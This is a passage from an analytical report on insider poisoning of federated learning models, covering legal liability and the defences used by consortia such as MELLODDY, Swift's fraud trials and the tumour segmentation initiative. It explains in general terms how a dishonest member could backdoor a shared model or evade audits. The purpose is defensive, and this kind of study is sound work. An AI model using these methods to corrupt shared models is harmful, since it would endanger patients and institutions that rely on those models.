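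The damage offence fits better. It applies to anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Siva Kumar and colleagues consider poisoning very likely to count as damage, but they were considering a customer of an online machine-learning service, not a member that helps train the model.

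*United States v. Thomas* (2017), decided by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, shows how the offence applies to an insider. Michael Thomas managed the computer systems of a software company, ClickMotive, and had full access to them. After the company fired his friend, he spent a weekend deleting more than 600 files, disabling backups and changing a setting so that staff would later lose remote access. He argued that he couldn't be guilty because his job included deleting files and taking systems offline. The court disagreed, holding that the Act covers intentional damage if the person had no permission to cause that particular damage.

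By the same reasoning, permission to send updates would not include permission to send a deliberately false one. This is an inference, since Thomas's case did not involve machine learning. ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, so the prosecution relied on general policies against harming the business. In a consortium, a permitted-use clause that allows only updates from the prescribed code would also make it much easier to prove that a false update was unauthorised.

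The law is less clear on when a model counts as damaged. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, conclude only that poisoning a healthcare dataset "could plausibly" violate the Act, and they ask when a system that learns from its inputs becomes damaged. The Fifth Circuit cites a test from an earlier case under which a system is damaged if it "has an unwanted characteristic", and a backdoor should meet that test. An attack that only slows training is harder to classify as damage, because the model still improves after every round.

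According to the Fifth Circuit, this offence also requires an insider to cause damage intentionally, so a hospital that labels its data carelessly wouldn't be guilty. A children's hospital that exaggerates its updates to make the shared model fit its own patients better probably wouldn't be either.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers similar conduct. Under section 3, a person commits an offence if they do something they know is unauthorised and either intend it to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or are reckless about whether it will. The maximum sentence is ten years. An act is unauthorised if the person responsible for the computer hasn't consented to it. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a dismissed employee had sent his former employer about five million emails, and the High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email doesn't extend to messages meant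 to disrupt its system. A court could treat a coordinator's consent to receive updates in the same way.

Directive 2013/40/EU requires EU countries to punish certain attacks on computer systems in their national law. One offence is intentionally damaging or altering computer data "without right", at least in cases that are not minor. An employee who secretly changes labels in a hospital's database fits this description well. A hospital's management that falsifies its own copies of the training data is harder to prosecute, because the hospital has the right to alter its own data. Prosecutors would have to show that the resulting model update damaged data on someone else's system. The directive also requires countries to hold organisations liable when someone in a leading position commits the offence for the organisation's benefit.

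### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training. The Act calls the second kind of attack "model poisoning", so the term there does not refer to false updates. The same article also requires, more generally, that these systems resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how they perform, but it is debatable whether that phrase covers a member with permission to take part.

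The duty under Article 15 falls on the provider, which is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In a consortium, this could be the lead member, a company that the members set up, or each hospital that puts the model into service as its own. A member that only sends updates has no duty under Article 15. A provider that neglects its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine may push the provider to adopt defences, but it doesn't punish the member that sent the poisoned updates.

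The EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The list includes models that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. A pneumonia detector would probably come under the later date as a medical device. A model that a drug company uses only to choose compounds for research would probably not be high-risk. Article 15 therefore adds little protection for some of the most common uses of cross-silo training.

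### Who answers to an injured patient or customer

A patient harmed by a missed pneumonia would normally claim against the hospital that treated them, because that is where they have a direct relationship. The patient would have to show that the hospital fell short of proper care, for example because a radiologist relied on the model without looking at the X-ray. If the hospital pays, it can try to recover the money from the member that planted the backdoor. Without an indemnity clause and evidence of who did it, the hospital bears the loss.

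A claim against the model's developers is less certain in the United States. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2018 that courts had generally not held software vendors liable for attacks under product liability law, and that there was no industry standard for judging whether a developer had been negligent. They added that it is hard to say which component caused a failure when a product combines the work of several parties. Federated models have this problem because they are built from several parties' contributions.

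EU law will soon favour the patient more. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Sabotage by a third party doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and if several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. If consortium members market a model together, any of them could therefore have to pay for injuries caused by another member's poisoning and then seek reimbursement from that member.

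The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a bank customer who loses money to a fraud that the model missed would have to rely on the contract with their own bank and on payment or consumer law. The bank would then have to pursue the culprit itself.

### Which insiders have reason to fear a penalty

An institution's management has the most to lose. It signed the contract, has assets to pay damages, and risks expulsion, a damaged reputation and prosecution. But it can also control much of the evidence about its intent and may be able to blame an employee. Deterrence should work best against management if signed updates and outside audits weaken that excuse.

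A current employee still risks dismissal and prosecution. In the United States, the other members may also be able to sue the employee directly, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims claim for their losses. However, few employees could pay for a ruined model, so the financial penalty is limited by what they have. Thomas was sentenced to the four months he had already served in prison and had to pay $131,391 in restitution.

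Thomas also doesn't fit the deterrence formula well. He gained no money from what he did, and he told the FBI that he was frustrated and wanted to make his successor's job harder. He left his resignation letter at the office that same weekend. An angry employee may not think about the chances of detection at all, and a consortium is more likely to stop one by requiring two people to approve any change to the training code or labels.

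A departing employee may keep access by accident. In *United States v. Eddings* (2025), a temporary worker left a cancer charity after about a week but could still read a board member's email until the charity disabled her access 41 days later. She and a friend used the messages to demand money. The Third Circuit overturned the friend's conviction for unauthorised access, with one judge dissenting, because the charity hadn't withdrawn the worker's permission before disabling her access and no contract tied that permission to her job.

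That case was about access, so a former engineer who sends a false update could still be guilty of causing damage. But if the hospital leaves the engineer's account active, the engineer is able to send the update and has a defence to the charge of unauthorised access. Employment contracts should end access automatically on the last working day, and the hospital should cancel the engineer's signing key at the same time.

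An intruder hasn't signed the contract and may live in a country that won't extradite. Even Thomas, whom investigators had identified, fled to Brazil and avoided arrest for nearly three years. If the chance of enforcement is 1%, the expected penalty in the lender example falls to 90,000, even with 90% attribution. The threat of a penalty can still influence the hospital, which decides how well to protect its training machine. A contract could reduce a hospital's liability for an intrusion if the hospital had followed the agreed security rules. This would give it a reason to follow them without making it fully liable for every attack.

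A fraud ring that feeds misleading payments to a bank already risks prosecution for the fraud, so a further charge for distorting the bank's model would add little to that risk.

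## Protections that consortia have used

Penalties won't stop an intruder abroad or a fraud ring, so protection against them depends on how a consortium runs its training. Consortia have published a good deal about keeping outsiders away from their data and stopping members from learning each other's secrets, but much less about stopping a member from corrupting the model.

### MELLODDY's yearly audit

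In a project called MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies trained a model to predict how compounds act on proteins. According to *MELLODDY* (2022), their combined data included more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) explain in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that the companies treated these data as trade secrets because patents did not yet protect most of the data.

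Each drug company in MELLODDY put its data in its own account on a shared cloud platform and wanted assurance that nobody could break in. Dieckmann and Göller report in *IT security of the MELLODDY platform* that before each yearly run, an independent security firm, cirosec, spent two weeks examining the platform's design, processes and code and trying to break in. The engineers then had two weeks to fix what it found, followed by a week of retesting. The drug companies decided which faults needed fixing, since their data were at risk.

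Each company then consulted its security team and voted on whether to take part. The run went ahead if at least six of the ten voted in favour. In the first two years, the project got all ten security teams to agree.

In both of those years, faults appeared after the audit, and fixing them meant changing code that cirosec had already checked. Experts from at least three of the drug companies reviewed each late change, according to Oldenhof and colleagues. Dieckmann and Göller consider this acceptable as long as the changes are small and easy to understand.

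These steps protect the companies from outsiders and from flaws in the shared software. They also make it hard for an engineer at a software supplier to slip in harmful code, because it would have to get past cirosec or reviewers from three companies. But the audit did not test whether a company's measurements were true. Training ran in cloud accounts that the companies owned, and only a company's own contact person could enter its account. This kept rivals out, but it also let a dishonest engineer with access work unobserved.

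### What the companies hid

MELLODDY's designers worried most about one company learning which compounds another was testing. Oldenhof and colleagues report that an attacker who sees a single company's update can tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's training data. Pejó (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, assessed such attacks and tested several protections. Differential privacy would have reduced the leakage, but the project rejected it because it lowered the model's accuracy too much.

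The companies used secure aggregation instead, with an extra mask that hid even the total from the coordinator. In the earlier example, three banks sent masked numbers of 60, −10 and −38, which add up to 12. If the banks share a secret number, 100, and each adds it to its masked number, the coordinator receives 160, 90 and 62, which add up to 312. Only the banks know to subtract 300 to recover the 12.

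This also hides damage from the coordinator. If one bank's false update lowers the true total to −82, the coordinator calculates 218 and cannot tell that 218 is worse than 312. MELLODDY's coordinator therefore could not inspect the combined update or test the resulting model on clean data. Only the drug companies could read the result and notice that a round had gone wrong.

The account that combined the updates belonged to Owkin, a technology company that supplied much of the software. This avoided the conflict of interest that arises when the leading member also coordinates, which Kuo and colleagues found to be common. With the extra mask, the companies did not have to trust Owkin with the model either.

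Secure aggregation hides who contributed what only if the group stays the same. If nine companies train in one round and ten in the next, others can learn something about the tenth from the difference between the two results. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a legal rule that companies may join or leave only in groups. Such a rule would also make tracing faults less precise. If three companies left together and a fault then disappeared in a new training run, the other seven would know only that at least one of the three had probably caused it.

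According to Pistoia Alliance's *Project MELLODDY webinar Q&A*, the project stored information about each operation on the platform in a distributed ledger, so that nobody running a central service could alter it. The ledger held only non-sensitive details. It could help to show that a company had run a training task, but not whether the update from that task was honest. The platform displayed test results to everyone without company names, so a company could see that someone's scores had dropped but not whose.

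Oldenhof and colleagues discuss the same difficulty when they ask how a consortium could pay members according to their contributions. Methods like Quality Inference require the group of participants to change from round to round, and MELLODDY's group stayed the same. Members could calculate their own scores, but the consortium would need a way to verify them, since a company might report a false score to earn more.

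### Whether any measure targeted poisoning

Dieckmann and Göller list two kinds of attack. An attacker might exploit technical weaknesses to steal data, or exploit the training method to learn a rival's secrets or "poison machine learning models". They cover only the first kind and, for privacy, refer readers to an earlier companion article by Pejó, Remeli and Ács. *Privacy @ MELLODDY* explains how the project limited leakage but does not discuss poisoning.

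Oldenhof and colleagues consider only honest-but-curious companies in their risk analysis. They argue that the code has been audited, and that a company that manipulates its training data can lose more accuracy than the others do. A company therefore has "no real incentive" to poison the model, as long as it needs a good model itself.

This argument takes an optimistic view of members that want to use the shared model, and it is more convincing for MELLODDY than for many consortia. A company that falsified its measurements would also train its own predictions on them, so it would be the first to suffer. It could repair some of the damage after the run by retraining its part of the model on the true values. But the argument doesn't apply to an intruder or an engineer with a grudge.

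The companies had one safeguard against bad data, which was shared software that each ran on its measurements before uploading them. The software put chemical structures into a standard form and checked whether the values were plausible. This check could catch an honest mistake, such as a concentration a thousand times too high because someone confused two units. But a company that wanted to cheat could choose plausible false values, and it ran the software on its own premises. The companies also removed structures and test names before the upload, so an investigator would have needed a company's help to compare a suspicious record with the original.

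The default weighting gave companies with more data more influence. Because the coordinator saw only masked numbers, each company had to scale its own update before sending it. A company that multiplied its update by three would have gained influence, like the hospital that overstates its number of X-rays.

### The shared trunk and the private heads

Each company's model had two parts. The "trunk" turned a description of a compound's structure into intermediate values, and all ten companies trained it together. The "head" turned those values into predictions for the company's own laboratory tests and never left the company. Pejó and colleagues explain that the layers nearest the output carry more information about what a compound does, so keeping them private reduces leakage.

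This split also limits a poisoner, who can't rewrite another company's head. But every head depends on the trunk. Suppose the trunk gives a compound the values 0.8 and 0.2, and company A's head doubles the first and subtracts the second. The score is 1.4, so A classes the compound as active. If a poisoner has shifted the trunk to give 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the score falls to −0.7 and A classes the compound as inactive.

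Company B's head may use the same values differently. If it doubles the second value and subtracts the first, the shift raises its score from −0.4 to 1.7, so B mistakes an inactive compound for an active one. A cheating company that doesn't know its rivals' heads can still cause errors, but it can't easily choose which ones.

A malicious company might get around this by making the trunk output the same values for a promising compound as for one known to be inactive. Every head would then treat the two compounds alike. It is hard to predict whether such a backdoor would last, since the other nine companies would keep training the trunk on their own data. Unlike the frozen layers in FedPer, MELLODDY's trunk kept changing, so a poisoner could still affect the other companies through it.

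The platform also let companies share part of a head for standard tests, such as safety checks, that several of them buy from the same laboratories. For those tests, a dishonest participant could have changed the final layer as well.

### Falling back on a company's own model

Every company in MELLODDY could compare the joint model with one trained only on its own data. Oldenhof and colleagues describe a tool that used held-out data to pick the better model for each prediction task. If poisoning had made the joint model worse than a company's own model at a task, the company would have used its own model for that task.

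This limits what general sabotage can achieve. The joint models typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one when classifying compounds, and 2% when estimating the strength of an effect. A company whose own model scored 0.70 out of 1 at classification would have gained about 0.012. A saboteur could have taken that gain away, but could hardly have left its rivals worse off than if they had never joined. The gain was larger for some tests, such as those for toxicity.

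The fallback doesn't protect against a backdoor, because a company would choose the joint model whenever it did better on ordinary compounds. It was also weaker in the last stage of each run. The companies first trained on part of their data and tested on the rest, then trained the final models on everything, which left no data to test them on. They assumed that the extra training data had made the models better. A member that corrupted only the final models would have passed every test, and its rivals would have had to wait for new laboratory results to find the errors.

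### Drug companies since MELLODDY

Later projects have paid more attention to who joins. A former AstraZeneca scientist told Amsen, for *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026), that companies that contributed a lot of data to MELLODDY got little out of it, while those that contributed little got more. Such results encourage members to hold data back, as the game-theoretic models predict.

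TuneLab, a platform run by the drug company Eli Lilly, interviews applicants about their scientific rigour and fit. By April 2026 it had admitted about 50 of the more than 600 companies that applied. Interviews can keep out a company with careless laboratory work, but they are less likely to expose one that plans to cheat, and they can't rule out a later intrusion. Lilly also competes with some of the companies whose data it trains on, so TuneLab lacks the separation between coordinator and competitors that MELLODDY had.

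Another project, FAITE, is running a pilot in which five drug companies train models for biologic drugs such as antibodies. A research director at Amgen, one of the five, told Amsen that data on these drugs come from varied tests, conditions and formats. Robust aggregation is hardest in a small group whose data differ this much.

Some researchers think companies should produce new data openly instead of making federated learning more complex. Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who took part in MELLODDY, suggested this to Amsen, and his company has joined Ligand-AI, a project that will publish its results. Open data make suspicious records much easier to trace, because anyone can look one up and repeat the measurement, but they don't help with the older data that companies won't publish.

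### Swift's fraud trials

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions, has tested federated learning for detecting fraud. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes the plan for a trial with 12 institutions. Swift would send its existing model for spotting unusual payments to each institution. The institutions would train it on their own data and return their updates to a server that Swift managed.

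Swift (2025) announced the results the following September. Thirteen institutions, including the banks ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, took part in the experiments. The model trained on ten million artificial transactions and was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The announcement omits the detection rates, so the improvement could have been from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. It also omits how many legitimate payments the model flagged.

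The planned design protected different parties in different ways:

- Keeping the transactions at each bank, in encrypted form, protects them from outsiders, from other banks and from Swift.
- A trusted execution environment at the server protects the updates and the model from the people who run the machine.
- Secure aggregation prevents the server from learning which bank contributed what.

All three measures deal with outsiders or leakage. None of them stops a bank from training on false fraud labels.

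Combining a trusted execution environment with secure aggregation may also provide more privacy than needed. The trusted execution environment alone could hide the updates from Swift's staff and still allow robust aggregation. Secure aggregation hides them from the server's program too. Dave and Santhanagopalan describe both as parts of the design, but Swift mentions only "privacy-enhancing technologies" in its results, so it is unclear whether the banks used both.

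One bank has less influence in a consortium of 13 than in one of five. With equal weights and a cap on the size of updates, one bank's opposing update would remove about 15% of a round's progress among 13 banks, compared with 40% among five. Swift is also a more neutral coordinator than a member bank would be, although its members own it.

Artificial transactions made the trial safe, but they also removed the motives for poisoning. No fraud ring could send payments through the banks to shape the training data, and no bank could gain by spoiling a model that its rivals would not use. With artificial data, one bank could also have safely reversed its fraud labels on purpose to test whether anyone noticed, but neither account mentions such a test.

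When it announced the results, Swift planned to add more institutions and then run a second phase with real transactions. Criminals could then, for the first time, influence the training through ordinary payments, so the banks would need a way to screen their records before that phase starts.

### Tumour scans from 71 sites

Hospitals have formed much larger groups. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used 6,314 cases from 71 sites to train a model to outline brain tumours, as part of the Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative led by the University of Pennsylvania. The average site had 89 cases, or 1.4% of the total, so one dishonest site of that size would have less influence than a member of the 50-member consortium discussed earlier.

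The initiative uses a software platform called OpenFL. Foley, Sheller and colleagues (2022) explain in *OpenFL* that each site sends the coordinator its updated model, along with figures such as the model's accuracy and the number of cases it trained on. The coordinator could use this information to look for a faulty site, by comparing each site's update with the others and asking a site to check its scans if its accuracy kept falling while the other sites' accuracy rose.

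Checking the accuracy that each site reports works best for catching honest mistakes. If the radiologists at one site count the swelling around a tumour as part of the tumour, the site's reported accuracy will probably be low, which will alert the coordinator to the problem. A dishonest site can report false figures, so the coordinator would have to rely on the update itself or test the site's model on the coordinator's own images.

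The initiative's software also gives hospitals ready-made models for outlining tumours and methods for combining several outlines into one. Foley and colleagues present these as aids for clinicians and researchers. If the sites all start from these models' outlines, their labels should also differ less, which would make a deliberately false set easier to spot.

Some of OpenFL's controls protect the hospitals from the coordinator. All parties agree on a written training plan before the work starts, and each hospital receives the code in advance so that its IT staff can inspect it. The coordinator can ask a hospital to run tasks in the plan, such as training or testing, but it can't send other commands. An intruder who took over the coordinator could still distribute a harmful model, but couldn't use the connection to run arbitrary programs on a hospital's machines.

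Other controls keep outsiders from connecting. Every site needs a digital certificate, and the site and the coordinator check each other's certificates before they exchange anything. OpenFL can issue certificates itself, but Foley and colleagues recommend this only for testing. For real use, they recommend an external certificate authority, because some institutions may not trust one run by a member.

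OpenFL also supports trusted execution environments at both the coordinator and the sites, so a consortium could use attested code to block false updates. Foley and colleagues mention Gramine, a tool that runs existing training code unmodified in such an environment, which removes one practical obstacle to using one.

A consortium can also write its own aggregation rule for OpenFL, such as a median or centred clipping. Someone would have to choose the rule, write it and test it on data that differ between hospitals.

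The initiative has run competitions to find better ways of combining updates. According to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, the main aims were to compare aggregation methods fairly and to see how well models worked at new hospitals. Entrants could also choose a subset of sites for each round to save time. A rule that leaves out slow sites could be adapted to leave out suspect ones. However, entrants scored on accuracy and speed have no reason to defend against a dishonest site.

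### Other hospital groups

Ordinary good practice in medical research can also help expose a bad contributor. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* describes atomCAT, a consortium that predicts outcomes for patients with anal cancer. The researchers registered their plan in advance and chose the model's inputs from expert opinion and earlier studies. They also left out one centre at a time, trained the model on the others, and tested its predictions at the centre left out.

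The test was meant to show whether the model would work at a new hospital. But if one centre had falsified many of its patients' outcomes, a model trained on the others would probably have predicted its records badly. The consortium would also have a model trained without that centre, which an auditor needs for the retraining test described earlier. The study reports consistent results, which is some evidence that no centre's data were grossly wrong. However, a centre with unusual patients would stand out in the same way as a dishonest one, and the study's test would not reveal a backdoor.

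This approach suits a small statistical model like atomCAT's better than a large image model, which would be expensive to retrain for every centre.

Canada's Digital Health and Discovery Platform is building a network that lets researchers analyse health data without moving patient information between institutions. The platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* describes work with partners across the country to test and strengthen its privacy protections, and the stated concern, as in MELLODDY, is leakage.

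### Singapore's advice

Government guidance can be more direct about dishonest members than the consortia are. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls*, a guide to setting up federated learning, lists "malicious or low-quality participant update" as one of seven risks. It recommends that the coordinator monitor statistics on the updates and consider robust aggregation, and that the members set rules for participation and contribution. It also states that secure aggregation does not solve the problem of poisoned updates.

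The guide puts malicious and poor updates in the same category, which makes sense during training, but the rules for members should separate them. A hospital that reports its own labelling mistake should be able to correct it without a penalty, or it will have a reason to keep quiet.

The guide recommends both secure aggregation and monitoring updates for signs of poisoning, but ordinary secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from seeing individual updates. A consortium that wants both needs proofs about the hidden updates or an attested coordinator.

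GovTech Singapore also advises giving each member its own certificate, cancelling it if the member leaves or suffers an intrusion, and recording the member's identity in the audit logs. This makes it harder for an outsider to pose as a hospital. But if the certificate only secures the connection and members don't sign their updates, the other members have to trust the coordinator's log to know who sent each update.

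The guide's minimum log for a pilot covers who took part, when each round started and ended, which settings the group used, who dropped out, and where the coordinator stored copies of the model. Those copies would help work out when a backdoor appeared, but the minimum log doesn't include the updates, which investigators would need to calculate influence scores.

The guide describes a form of differential privacy in which each member limits the effect of individual records on its update and adds noise before sending it. This could also weaken poisoning by outsiders, since a few false payments or X-rays would have less effect on an honest member's update. A dishonest member could skip this step because it runs on the member's own machine.

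### Comparing the consortia

In the table, "not reported" means that the published accounts don't mention a measure, though the members may have used it. The entries for TuneLab come from a news article, which would leave out most technical details. The entries for the tumour initiative describe what OpenFL provides, and the hospitals may have added other measures.

| Consortium | Members | Admission | Contract | Audit | Visibility of updates | Robust aggregation | Tracing |
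|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | 10 drug companies | Partners in a joint research project | Terms not reported | Outside security audit before each yearly run | Coordinator sees neither single updates nor the total | Not reported | Ledger of operations, but masked updates |
| TuneLab | About 50 companies admitted | Interview about scientific rigour and fit | Access to models in return for training on members' data | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
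| Swift trials | 13 financial institutions | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Design hides each bank's update from the server | Not reported | Not reported |
| Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative | 71 sites | Certificate for each site | Training plan that all sites agree to | Code open to inspection by each site | Coordinator receives each site's update | Possible with a custom rule | Certificate identifies the sender to the coordinator |
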